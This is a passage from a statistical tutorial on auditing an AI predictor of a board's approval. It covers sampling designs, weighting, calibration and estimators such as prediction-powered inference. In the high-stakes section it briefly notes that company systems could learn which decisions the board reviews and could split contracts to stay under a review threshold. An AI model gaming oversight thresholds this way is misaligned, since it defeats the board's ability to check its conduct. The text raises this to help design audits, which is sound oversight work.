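| Predictor rejects | 4,000 | 60% | 0.490 | 1,960 | 16 | 51 |

For estimating how often the board would reject a decision, 400 reviews split by Neyman's rule are worth about 479 split proportionally.

The rule requires the rates that the auditor is trying to estimate. An auditor can take them from an earlier quarter or a small pilot, but a small pilot can miss rare errors. If the true false endorsement rate is 2%, a pilot of 50 endorsed decisions has a 36% chance of containing no rejections. The estimated *S_h* would then be zero, and the formula would assign no reviews to the endorsed decisions, where the most dangerous errors are. Assuming a rate that is somewhat too high is safer. Assuming 5% instead of 2% changes the split only to 366 and 34.

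The best split also depends on what the directors want to know. If they care only about the false endorsement rate, all 400 reviews should go to endorsed decisions. If they also want to know how well the predictor works in each department, each department needs enough reviews for its own estimate. Dividing the reviews by two predicted verdicts, three levels of stakes and four departments makes 24 strata, with an average of only about 17 reviews each. It is usually better to merge strata that don't need separate estimates.

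Another way to get a representative sample is to draw several and keep the one most like the full collection. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Metric Match* to estimate how closely an AI judge's scores track human scores. They had other AI models score every text, drew 20 random subsets, and kept the one in which the judge's agreement with those models was closest to its agreement with them over all the texts. With 5 to 50 human-scored texts, the average error was 18.7% lower than with an ordinary random subset. The method also outperformed a sample spread evenly over the judge's scores.

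An auditor has reasons to be cautious about this method. It beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, and the two were about even with 50 texts, so it may offer little to a board that gives 400 verdicts. Unell and colleagues also deliberately gave up unbiased estimates, whose errors average to zero over many draws. Their method relies on the assumption that a subset typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. An audit that made this assumption could miss a mistake that the predictor shares with the other models.

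### High stakes and large sums

At an inclusion probability of 0.004, the board would see the company's largest contract about once in 250 quarters. If a few decisions are big enough to threaten the company, the auditor should put them in a top-stakes stratum and send all of them to the board. Suppose 40 decisions in the quarter each commit more than $250,000. Reviewing all 40 leaves 360 reviews for the other 99,960 decisions. The 40 add no sampling error because the board judges every one.

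The company's systems can easily learn that the board reads everything above $250,000, so good results in that stratum are weak evidence about the rest of the log. A system could also stay below a fixed threshold by splitting a $260,000 contract into two $130,000 contracts, which is another reason for the shared reference numbers.

A more gradual approach is to make the inclusion probability proportional to the money at stake, which financial auditors call monetary-unit sampling. If decision *i* commits *x_i* dollars, then

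*π_i* = *n* *x_i* / Σ *x_j*.

Suppose the quarter's decisions commit $200 million in total. With 400 reviews, each decision's probability of selection is its amount divided by $500,000, so a $4,000 claim has a 0.8% chance and a $50,000 contract has a 10% chance. The auditor always reviews decisions of $500,000 or more and recalculates the probabilities for the rest.

This design suits a board that wants to know how much money the company committed against its wishes. If no decision reaches $500,000, every sampled decision represents $500,000 of the total, whatever its size. If the board rejected 10 of the 400, the estimate would be $5 million, or 2.5% of the money.

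But money is an imperfect measure of stakes. Leaving a safety complaint unanswered may involve no payment, and this formula gives a $0 decision no chance of being selected.

### Correcting for unequal chances

When inclusion probabilities differ, the raw results are misleading. Suppose the auditor uses Neyman's split, and the board rejects 7 of the 349 decisions that the predictor endorsed and 31 of the 51 that it rejected. That is 38 out of 400, or 9.5%, which is more than twice the true rate of 4.32%. The figure is too high because the auditor sampled a larger share of the decisions that the board tends to reject.

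The standard correction, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, is to weight each verdict by one over its inclusion probability. Let *y_i* be 1 if the board rejects decision *i* and 0 if it approves. The estimated number of rejections in the whole log is the sum, over the sampled decisions, of

*y_i* / *π_i*.

Each endorsed decision in the sample stands for 96,000/349 ≈ 275 decisions, and each rejected one for 4,000/51 ≈ 78. The estimate is 7 × 275.07 + 31 × 78.43 ≈ 4,357 rejections, or 4.36% of the log.

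The correction works because decision *i* enters the sample with probability *π_i* and then contributes *y_i*/*π_i*, so its average contribution over many draws is *y_i*, however bad the predictor is. The inclusion probability can depend on anything in the log, including the predicted verdict, but not on the board's verdict, which nobody knows yet. The same weighting works for prediction errors. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) divides the difference between each label and its prediction by how likely the item was to be labelled, relative to uniform sampling.

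An estimate that is right on average can still be unreliable if some of the inclusion probabilities are tiny. Under monetary-unit sampling, a $5 refund has an inclusion probability of 0.00001. If the auditor drew it and the board rejected it, that one verdict would count as 100,000 rejections, which is the entire log. If the board would reject the refund, the estimate would be slightly too low in almost every quarter, because the draw would miss it, and far too high in the rare quarter when the auditor drew it. When the auditor draws each decision independently, a decision that the board would reject adds (1 − *π*)/*π* to the variance of the estimated total, where *π* is the decision's inclusion probability. That is 249 for a probability of 0.004 and almost 100,000 for a probability of 0.00001.

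The usual solution is to set a floor under the inclusion probabilities. The freight company's auditor could spread 100 of the 400 reviews evenly over the log and allocate the other 300 by money:

*π_i* = 0.001 + 300 *x_i* / Σ *x_j*.

No verdict can then count for more than 1,000 decisions, and the unanswered safety complaint has a chance of reaching the board. The floor here is a quarter of the average inclusion probability. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same ratio in the main experiments of *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, with a floor of 5% and an average of 20%. A floor also helps an auditor who wants to test the results as they arrive. Some such tests accumulate evidence by betting on each verdict, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that very small inclusion probabilities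 reduce the size of the bets the test can validly make.

### Related decisions

Directors may find it easier to read 20 claims from the same storm than 20 unrelated decisions, because they only have to learn the background once. The auditor could therefore draw 20 groups of 20 related decisions instead of 400 separate ones. But verdicts within a group tend to be alike. If the board has already rejected several settlements because the claims system misread the same insurance clause, its verdict on another settlement from that group adds little information.

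A standard formula in survey statistics measures the loss. Let *m* be the number of decisions per group and *ρ* the correlation between the verdicts on two decisions in the same group. The correlation is 0 if decisions in a group are no more alike than decisions from different groups, and 1 if the board always gives the whole group the same verdict. With groups of equal size, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about

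1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

For groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 400 reviews give only as much information as 400/2.9 ≈ 138 independent ones. An auditor who ignored this would report a margin of error too small by a factor of about 1.7. Grouping would be worthwhile only if it cut the reading time per decision by roughly two-thirds. Smaller groups lose much less information. With groups of five, the factor is 1.4 and the 400 reviews are equivalent to about 286 independent ones.

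If the auditor draws decisions one by one from the whole log, related decisions don't weaken the estimate for that quarter. They do matter if the board wants to use the result to predict the next quarter. One faulty pricing rule might have caused most of this quarter's objections. The company might fix the rule or use it twice as often, and sampling more quotes would do little to help the board predict which. It may be worth logging the rule's adoption as a separate decision, so that the directors can judge it directly.

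### Adapting the sample to earlier verdicts

An auditor can also adjust the inclusion probabilities as verdicts come in. Gao and colleagues developed a method for doing this when several AI judges have scored every item and people can label only some of them. It starts by sampling uniformly until it has at least 30 human labels. A statistical model then uses those labels to estimate how much human verdicts vary among items that look alike, and the method updates that model as more labels arrive. For an item with features *z*, the inclusion probability is

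*π*(*z*) = *σ*(*z*)/*τ*, kept between the floor and 1,

where *σ*(*z*) is the estimated standard deviation of the human verdict and *τ* is a constant that keeps the average within budget. This is Neyman's rule with a separate stratum for each kind of item.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems and choose the better one. They estimated how often an AI judge made the same choice as the person, which was about 62% of the time. The method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best competing method. But the competing method also adapted its sampling, and it calculated its interval differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much an auditor would gain over uniform sampling.

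In a test on simulated data with everything else held fixed, adaptive sampling needed 10.4% fewer human labels than uniform sampling to produce an interval 6 points wide. Sampling the items about which the AI judges were most uncertain did about as well as uniform sampling, and sampling those on which they disagreed did much worse. The choice of items should depend on how much people's verdicts vary, and AI judges can be unsure about cases that people find easy.

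How the interval was calculated mattered more than which items were chosen. With uniform sampling in both cases, Gao and colleagues' method needed 1,186 labels for an interval 7 points wide, 36.4% fewer than a standard method.

Other researchers have found no clear gain from choosing items by uncertainty. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, re-examined a scheme that Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2024. Its rate of human labeling is an equal mix of a constant rate and one that is higher where a model seems likely to be wrong. When Sfyraki and Wang ran the original code on a survey about two politicians, a constant rate alone gave slightly narrower intervals than the mixture. They then compared the scheme with their own rule, which soon settles at a constant rate, on the survey, politeness ratings, wine reviews and simulated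 data. The two methods gave intervals of about the same width on each dataset.

Sfyraki and Wang also prove that some adaptive sampling rules can't do better than always sampling at the budgeted rate. The proof covers only rules that never exceed that rate and that set the probability of requesting the next label using past items, before the auditor looks at the next one. If the probability is *p*, the part of the variance that the auditor can control is the expected squared prediction error divided by *p*. The auditor can reduce it only by raising *p*, so the best policy is to stay at the budgeted rate throughout.

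The proof doesn't apply to Neyman's rule or to the method from Gao and colleagues, because both use the current item to set its probability. The experiments are more relevant, since the scheme from Zrnic and Candès also uses the current item. The results suggest that an auditor shouldn't expect much from a model's estimate of its own uncertainty, at least on data like these.

Whether a rule of this kind helps depends on how much *σ*(*z*) differs between items and on whether the auditor can estimate those differences. Gao and colleagues show that, when neither the floor nor the ceiling binds, the best such rule lowers the variance by Var(*σ*)/*ρ* compared with uniform sampling, where *ρ* here means the average inclusion probability. If human verdicts vary equally on every item, the gain is zero. In the simulated data, the gain was possible because the outcomes for 20% of the items were much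 closer to a coin toss than the outcomes for the rest.

The method from Gao and colleagues also assumes that the items keep coming from the same population and that human labels contain no noise. A board's verdicts are unlikely to meet either condition. The method is more robust to bad AI judges, because the random draw corrects for their mistakes. When the researchers biased the judges or gave them highly correlated errors, the intervals still contained the true value at least as often as they should.

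For the freight company, dividing the log by predicted verdict already captures a large difference in *σ*, which is 0.14 for endorsed decisions and 0.49 for rejected ones. An adaptive method would have to find further differences among the 96,000 endorsed decisions, with only about seven rejections a quarter to learn from.

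## Estimating the gap between predicted and real approval

The board's verdicts can be used to measure both how well the predictor anticipates the board's judgments and how much of what the company does the board would approve. Either can be high while the other is low. An excellent predictor could correctly show that the board would reject half of the company's decisions, and a company whose board has nothing to object to could be using a worthless predictor.

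Suppose the freight company's auditor draws a simple random sample of 400 decisions, and the verdicts come out like this:

| | Board approves | Board rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor endorses | 374 | 8 | 382 |
| Predictor rejects | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Total | 381 | 19 | 400 |

These counts are close to what the full log would give on average, but by chance the sample has a couple more predicted rejections than the expected 16.

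### Agreement and discrimination

The predictor and the board agree on 385 of the 400 decisions, or 96.25%, but a predictor that endorsed every decision would have agreed with the board on 381. The agreement rate therefore gives little information about discrimination, the ability to tell the decisions the board would approve from those it would reject.

Cohen's kappa is a common attempt to fix this. It compares the agreement rate, *A*, with the agreement expected by chance, *C*:

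*κ* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

For the whole log, *A* is 96.48%. If the predictor assigned its 96,000 endorsements at random, both verdicts would be favorable on 0.96 × 0.9568 = 91.85% of decisions and both unfavorable on 0.04 × 0.0432 = 0.17%, so *C* is about 92.03%. Kappa is then (0.9648 − 0.9203)/(1 − 0.9203) ≈ 0.56. The predictor achieves a little over half of the possible improvement over random guessing, so it looks much weaker by this measure than by its 96% agreement rate.

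Overall agreement can be high even when most refusals are missed. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 emergency patients who were at the hospital for something other than a stroke, along with the relative, partner or friend each would want to decide for them. The patients said which treatment they would choose if they had a stroke, and their companions separately made the same choices for them. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, patient and companion agreed in 192 of 200 pairs. But only five patients refused the drug, and the companions of four of them accepted it.

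| | Freight predictor (whole log) | Patients' companions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Agreement if every answer were yes | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| False endorsement rate | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Missed-rejection rate | 44% | 80% |

Companions who had always said yes would have agreed with the patients more often than the real ones did.

Bryant and colleagues thought that kappa understated the companions' performance, because it tends to be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. They also reported AC1, another chance-corrected measure, which was 0.96 for the same answers. Their objection to kappa has some merit. If the freight company's board came to approve 99% of decisions, and the predictor stayed just as good at recognizing both acceptable and objectionable ones, kappa would fall from 0.56 to 0.34. A director might mistake this for the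 predictor getting worse. But a director can't use an AC1 of 0.96 to tell how many objections get through, since that score is compatible with missing four refusals out of five.

The auditor should instead report the false endorsement rate and the missed-rejection rate, each with a 95% interval. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true value in about 95% of samples. In the example, the board rejects 8 of 382 endorsed decisions, so the false endorsement rate is 2.1%. Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, gives an interval from 1.1% to 4.1%. The missed-rejection rate is 8 out of 19, or 42%, with an interval from 23% to 64%.

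The second interval is wide because the sample contains only 19 objections. Neyman's split, with 349 endorsed and 51 rejected decisions, barely narrows it. The earlier counts from that design gave an estimate of 44%, with an interval of about 27% to 63%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the seven endorsed decisions that the board rejected, each of which represents 275 others.

### Calibration

If the predictor gives probabilities, the auditor can also check its calibration. A predictor is well calibrated if the board approves about 90% of the decisions it gives a 90% chance of approval, and likewise at other levels. To check this, the auditor usually sorts decisions into bands by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each band with the share the board approves.

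Suppose that a version of the freight company's predictor gives probabilities, and that the board's verdicts on the whole log are again known:

| Predicted chance of approval | Decisions | Average prediction | Board would approve | Rejections predicted | Rejections by the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 80,000 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 160 | 800 |
| 90% to 99% | 12,000 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 480 | 480 |
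| 50% to 90% | 4,000 | 75.0% | 84.0% | 1,000 | 640 |
| Under 50% | 4,000 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 3,200 | 2,400 |

The average prediction over the whole log is 95.16%, close to the true approval rate of 95.68%. In the top band, where nobody would think to check the decisions, the board would reject five times as many as predicted, yet the gap in approval rates is only 0.8 percentage points. The table should therefore show predicted and actual rejections as well as percentages.

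An auditor has to estimate the board's columns from reviews, and the top band is the hardest to measure. A random sample of 400 reviews would include about 320 decisions from that band. The board would reject about three of them on average, while the predictor's probabilities imply 0.6 rejections. The difference is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a single quarter could easily show one rejection or six.

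People can be badly calibrated about this kind of prediction too. Bryant and colleagues asked the companions how certain they were of each guess, on a scale from 0 to 10. Average certainty was 8.4 for the clot-dissolving drug and 7.5 for a complicated clinical trial, but the companions' guesses about the trial matched the patients' answers only 49% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

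### How well people and models predict others' choices

A board can judge its predictor's error rates by comparing them with how often people wrongly predict each other's choices. Medicine has the largest body of evidence on this, because relatives often have to decide for patients who can't. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices in hypothetical scenarios about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the legal next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

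The studies tabulated in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* show similar agreement, with a median of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%. One exception among them, a 1994 study by Daniel Sulmasy, found that surrogates who had talked with the patient about such choices were more accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Where the scenarios gave no figures, the rule relied on whether the prognosis sounded good or bad. It was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios, which were easier than average. An auditor should likewise compare the predictor with a short rule, such as "the board rejects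 anything over $50,000 without two quotes". If the rule predicts the verdicts as well as the predictor does, the predictor has learned little about this board.

AI models show a similar pattern. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's choices in 13 new pairs. It was right 74% of the time when given the person's 13 earlier choices, 71% when given the written instructions, and 65% when given no information about the person. Information about the person therefore added only six to nine percentage points. With the earlier choices, the model was right on 99% of the easy questions and 69% of the hard ones.

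Written instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude described a person's preferences from their earlier choices, predictions from that description were right 73% of the time. Where the two kinds of information differed in accuracy, 56% of people chose the one that worked better for them, which is not reliably better than guessing. This might be a reason for a company to train its predictor on the board's past verdicts as well as its written policies, although lotteries are much simpler than freight decisions.

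A fairer standard than 100% accuracy is how well people reproduce their own answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of about 1,000 people, built from long interviews. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. For a board, the corresponding ceiling depends on label noise.

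There is still little evidence from settings closer to an endorsement predictor. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, found 86.7% agreement between people and an AI proxy they had trained to make resuscitation decisions for them, but the study had 15 participants and five scenarios. Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, built a model to predict which permissions users would grant an AI agent. The model's design rules out contradictory predictions, such as refusing access to a calendar while allowing changes to it, though consistent predictions can still be wrong. Cui and colleagues report strong performance on simulated and real decisions.

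None of these percentages is a suitable target for the freight company. Its board approves nearly everything, so even a poor predictor would beat the medical surrogates' 68% accuracy. It is more useful to compare the predictor with simple rules, and if possible with a director or senior employee, on the same sample of decisions.

### Estimating how much the board would approve

Averaging the predictions is the quickest way to estimate the company's approval rate, and it gives 96% in the example. This is close to the true rate of 95.68% only because the predictor's 1,920 false endorsements and 1,600 false rejections nearly cancel out. Hullman and colleagues object to a similar shortcut in social science, where researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's in one setting and then treat its answers as human in another. They recommend collecting some human answers and using them to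 statistically correct the model's answers.

The auditor's simplest alternative is to ignore the predictions and use the share of sampled decisions that the board approves. Let *y_i* now be 1 if the board approves decision *i* and 0 if it rejects it. The estimate is the sample mean *ȳ* = 381/400 = 95.25%. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over many draws, is

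√(0.9568 × 0.0432 / 400) = 0.0102, or 1.02 percentage points.

The difference estimator starts from the average prediction over the whole log and corrects it by the average error in the sample. If *f_i* is 1 when the predictor endorses decision *i* and 0 when it rejects it, and *F̄* is the average of *f_i* over the log, the estimate is

*F̄* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y_i* − *f_i*).

In the sample, the predictor endorsed 382 decisions and the board approved 381, so the predictions were too favorable by 1 in 400, or 0.25 percentage points. Subtracting this from 96% gives an estimate of 95.75%.

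This correction gives the board's true approval rate on average, however bad the predictor is. The sum can be rearranged as *ȳ* + (*F̄* − *f̄*), where *f̄* is the average prediction in the sample. Because the auditor draws the sample at random, *ȳ* equals the board's true approval rate on average, and the part in parentheses averages to zero. This holds even for a predictor that always gives the opposite of the board's verdict.

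A bad predictor makes the estimate less precise. The sample mean is uncertain because the sample may contain too many or too few of the 4,320 decisions the board would reject. The difference estimator's uncertainty comes from the predictor's 3,520 errors. The variance of *y_i* − *f_i* is 0.0352 − 0.0032² ≈ 0.0352, and the standard error is √(0.0352/400), or 0.94 points. If the predictor had picked its 4,000 rejections at random, the standard error would have been 1.41 points, and the sample mean alone would have been more precise.

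Survey statisticians used this estimator long before AI judges existed. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed a broader framework for combining a model's predictions with a smaller set of real observations. The framework gives valid confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients without assumptions about the model. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for averages, it is the difference estimator.

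### Weighting the prediction

The difference estimator trusts the predictor too much. If the sample contains one more predicted rejection than it should, the formula assumes that it also contains one approval too few. But the board approves 98% of the decisions the predictor endorses and 40% of those it rejects. Replacing an endorsed decision with a rejected one therefore lowers the expected number of approvals by 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58. The remedy is to multiply the correction by a weight *λ*:

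*ȳ* + *λ*(*F̄* − *f̄*).

A weight of 0 gives the sample mean and a weight of 1 gives the difference estimator. The best weight is the covariance of verdicts and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. For yes-or-no predictions, this equals the gap of 0.58. The auditor can estimate it from the sample as 374/382 − 7/18 ≈ 0.59. Predicted approval is 96% in the log but 95.5% in the sample, so the estimate of real approval is 95.25% + 0.59 × 0.5% ≈ 95.55%.

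With the best weight, the variance falls by a share equal to the squared correlation between predictions and verdicts, *ρ*². Here *ρ*² is about 0.31. The standard error falls to 0.84 points, and the 400 reviews are worth

400 / (1 − *ρ*²) ≈ 582

reviews analyzed without the predictor.

The auditor can get the same estimate more simply by calculating the board's approval rate separately for endorsed and rejected decisions, then weighting each rate by that group's share of the log: 0.96 × 374/382 + 0.04 × 7/18 ≈ 95.55%. This is close to stratified sampling. Sampling the two groups proportionally gives a standard error of 0.84 points, which Neyman's split would reduce to 0.77.

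Gains in other settings have been similar. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used image classifiers' own confidence to help estimate their accuracy, which helped as much as having about 50% more human labels would. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined 30 human-labelled searches with an AI judge's ratings of 60,000 others. This reduced the standard error of a measure of search quality from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would give on their own. Using 3,000 of the AI-rated searches worked nearly as well as all 60,000. The freight company already has predictions for 250 times as many decisions as the board reviews, so more predictions would add almost nothing.

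A predictor can score well and still save few reviews. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examines AI models that imitate particular people using their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. In earlier work, these "digital twins" had predicted answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Wang and colleagues found that the twins could reproduce average results while revealing little about which individuals differed from the average. They point out that shuffling the predictions among people would leave the average unchanged but remove any information about individuals. Similarly, a freight predictor that rejected a random 4.32% of decisions would match the board's approval rate exactly but would not help estimate it.

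If the company blocks every decision that the predictor rejects, it carries out only the 96,000 endorsed decisions, of which the board would approve 98%. The prediction is the same for all of them, so it can't make the estimate more precise, and the difference estimator becomes the plain sample mean. Predicted probabilities would help a little more than yes-or-no predictions, since the bands in the calibration table account for about 5% of the variance in the board's verdicts on endorsed decisions.

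### Working backwards from error rates

The Rogan-Gladen correction takes a different route. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let *θ* be the true approval rate, *q*₁ the share of approvable decisions that the predictor endorses, and *q*₀ the share of objectionable decisions that it rejects. The predictor's endorsements are a mixture of correct and false ones, so the share of decisions it endorses is

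*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In the whole log, *q*₁ is 94,080/95,680 = 98.3% and *q*₀ is 2,400/4,320 = 55.6%. With the exact values, the formula gives 95.68%. The auditor has only the sample, where *q*₁ is 374/381 and *q*₀ is 11/19, which give an estimate of 96.1%.

This method is useful because the auditor can measure *q*₁ and *q*₀ on a separate set of calibration cases, such as old decisions on which the board has already ruled. But the estimate is then accurate only if the predictor recognizes approvable and objectionable decisions as well in the log as it did in the calibration cases. Suppose the old cases were mostly flagrant violations, and the predictor caught 80% of them. The formula would give an approval rate of 97.0%, and the auditor would report about 3,000 objectionable decisions in the log when there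 were 4,320. The sample mean and the difference estimator don't need this assumption because their verdicts come from a random sample of the log.

Even when the assumption holds, Rogan-Gladen needs more verdicts here than asking the board directly. Let *m*₁ be the number of calibration cases that the board approved and *m*₀ the number it rejected. Since the auditor knows *p* exactly, the standard error is approximately

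√( *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ ) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

With 400 calibration cases, Rogan-Gladen has a standard error of 1.34 points at the best split, which is about 340 approvals and 60 rejections. Direct sampling of 400 cases gives 1.02 points. Rogan-Gladen would need about 690 cases, or 1.7 times as many, to match that. If the auditor calibrated on a random sample of the log, which would contain fewer rejections than the best split, the ratio would rise to 2.2. Rogan-Gladen is less precise because its denominator is 0.54 here, and dividing by it nearly doubles any error in the numerator. As the predictor approaches random guessing, the denominator approaches zero and the formula becomes unusable.

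Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two families of methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, in large samples with yes-or-no verdicts, the difference estimator is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen, and that the two are equally precise only when the judge is perfect. The optimally weighted version is at least as precise as either and reaches the theoretical limit of precision for this kind of data. In simulations with judges that were right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of the weighted version.

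Another test used Chatbot Arena data, with three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and another model. Two AI judges predicted which answer people had preferred, and a random 10% of the human choices served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the weighted version's 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The unweighted version's intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and Rogan-Gladen's were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Treating the AI verdicts as human ones was the worst method, because its intervals never contained the true value in three of the six cases.

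The comparison leaves out the sample mean. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given an interval about 0.25 wide by the standard formula, so the AI judges probably didn't help. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply squared correlations between about 0.02 and 0.22, well below the freight predictor's 0.31. The study is good evidence for choosing the weighted difference estimator over Rogan-Gladen, but not for expecting any predictor to reduce the number of reviews needed.

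### Small samples

In large samples, the weighted estimator can't do worse than the sample mean, because a useless predictor gets a weight near zero. Mani and colleagues showed that this guarantee fails in small ones. The auditor has to estimate the weight from the same few verdicts, and errors in the weight add to the uncertainty. If predictions and verdicts both followed bell curves, the weighted estimator would beat the sample mean only if their correlation exceeded

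1 / √(*n* − 2).

The minimum correlation is 0.05 for 400 reviews and 0.24 for 20. The freight predictor's correlation of 0.56 is well above both, but its verdicts are far from bell-shaped. A random sample of 30 reviews has a 29% chance of containing no predicted rejections, in which case the auditor can't estimate the weight.

The reported interval can also be too narrow. When the auditor uses the same verdicts to choose the weight and to estimate the approval rate, the usual formula never gives a standard error larger than the sample mean's, even when the true error is larger. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data where predictions and labels had a correlation of 0.81. With 20 labels, intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 87% of the time.

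Their remedy is cross-fitting. The auditor uses half of the verdicts to choose the weight and the other half to make the estimate, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. On the protein data, the cross-fitted estimate needed about 20 labels to beat the sample mean. A board that audits every quarter can more easily fix the weight in advance, using the previous quarter's data. This works because any weight that doesn't depend on the new verdicts keeps the estimate right on average.

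Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used a large set of simulations to develop rules of thumb and a software package called evalstats. The package gives no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. If the squared correlation between judge and humans is below 0.2, Arawjo advises against using the judge, because the gain can be as small as 6%. Arawjo suggests aiming for 0.4, where human labels combined with the judge's were worth about 1.5 times as much as human labels alone. The freight predictor, at 0.31, is between these two values. The simulations covered AI judges of text and comparisons between systems, so the cutoffs are only a rough guide for a board's verdicts.

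A predictor that sometimes errs can still agree perfectly with the principals in a small sample. The freight predictor, for example, has a 34% chance of agreeing with the board on all 30 decisions in a random sample. The difference estimator would then make no correction and give a standard error of zero. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary cases to the sample, one false endorsement and one false rejection, and disclosing them. These leave the estimated bias at zero but keep the confidence interval from shrinking to zero width.

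The correction is also needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to false findings in about 37% of tests that used its raw yes-or-no scores, when the rate should have been 5%. The freight company would run this risk if it compared two departments by predicted approval alone. The predictor might be more lenient toward one department, which would make that department's conduct look better than the other's.

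### Keeping tuning and test verdicts apart

All the estimates that use predictions assume that the predictor works the same way on reviewed decisions as on any others. This assumption fails if the company has already used the board's verdicts on those decisions to improve the predictor. Suppose the company retrains the predictor on the 400 verdicts, and the predictor memorizes them but otherwise behaves as before. Its predictions now match all 400 verdicts, while about 3,500 errors remain in the rest of the log. An auditor who reused the same verdicts would find a false endorsement rate of zero, and the difference estimator would return the uncorrected 96%. Only the sample mean would be unaffected, because it doesn't use the predictions.

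Milder forms of tuning cause the same problem. Arawjo counts even reading through the disagreements and adjusting the judge's instructions as tuning. Moving the threshold at which a probability becomes an endorsement would also count, and so would choosing the predictor that agrees best with the sample.

The auditor can avoid this by scoring only the predictions the company logged before the draw. The company can then use the verdicts to train the next version, which the auditor tests on the following quarter's sample. If the company can't wait, the auditor can set aside a random 100 of the 400 verdicts for tuning before anyone looks at them, and test the revised predictor on the other 300. If the revised predictor fails that test and the company changes it again, the next test will need new verdicts.

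## How many judgments are needed and what they cost

The freight company's directors agreed to give 400 verdicts a quarter because that was all they had time for. That many verdicts are enough to estimate the board's approval rate to within about two percentage points, but far too few to show that the predictor wrongly endorses fewer than one decision in a thousand.

### Estimating a rate within a margin

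If the board would approve a share *p* of the *N* decisions in the log, and the auditor draws *n* of them at random, the variance of the estimated approval rate is approximately

(1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

The first factor is the finite-population correction. It shrinks the variance because the auditor no longer has to guess about the decisions already reviewed. With 400 reviews out of 100,000 it is 0.996, so the auditor can ignore it. For a 95% margin of error *d*, the number of reviews is then

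*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

With an approval rate of 95.68%, a margin of error of two percentage points requires 397 reviews, and a margin of one point requires 1,588. The formula doesn't include the size of the log, so a company with ten million decisions a quarter would need no more reviews than this one.

The auditor has to guess *p* in advance, and a bad guess can mean many more reviews. If the board really approved only 90% of decisions, a two-point margin would take 865 reviews. By using the predictions, the weighted estimator from the previous section would cut the 1,588 reviews by about 31%, to about 1,090.

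The error rates need separate sample-size calculations. To estimate a false endorsement rate of 2% to within one percentage point, the auditor needs 753 reviews of endorsed decisions, and the yes-or-no predictions can't reduce that number. The missed-rejection rate is harder to estimate. Even a margin of ten percentage points requires about 95 decisions that the board rejects, and a simple random sample would need about 2,200 decisions to include that many.

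### Claiming that errors are rare

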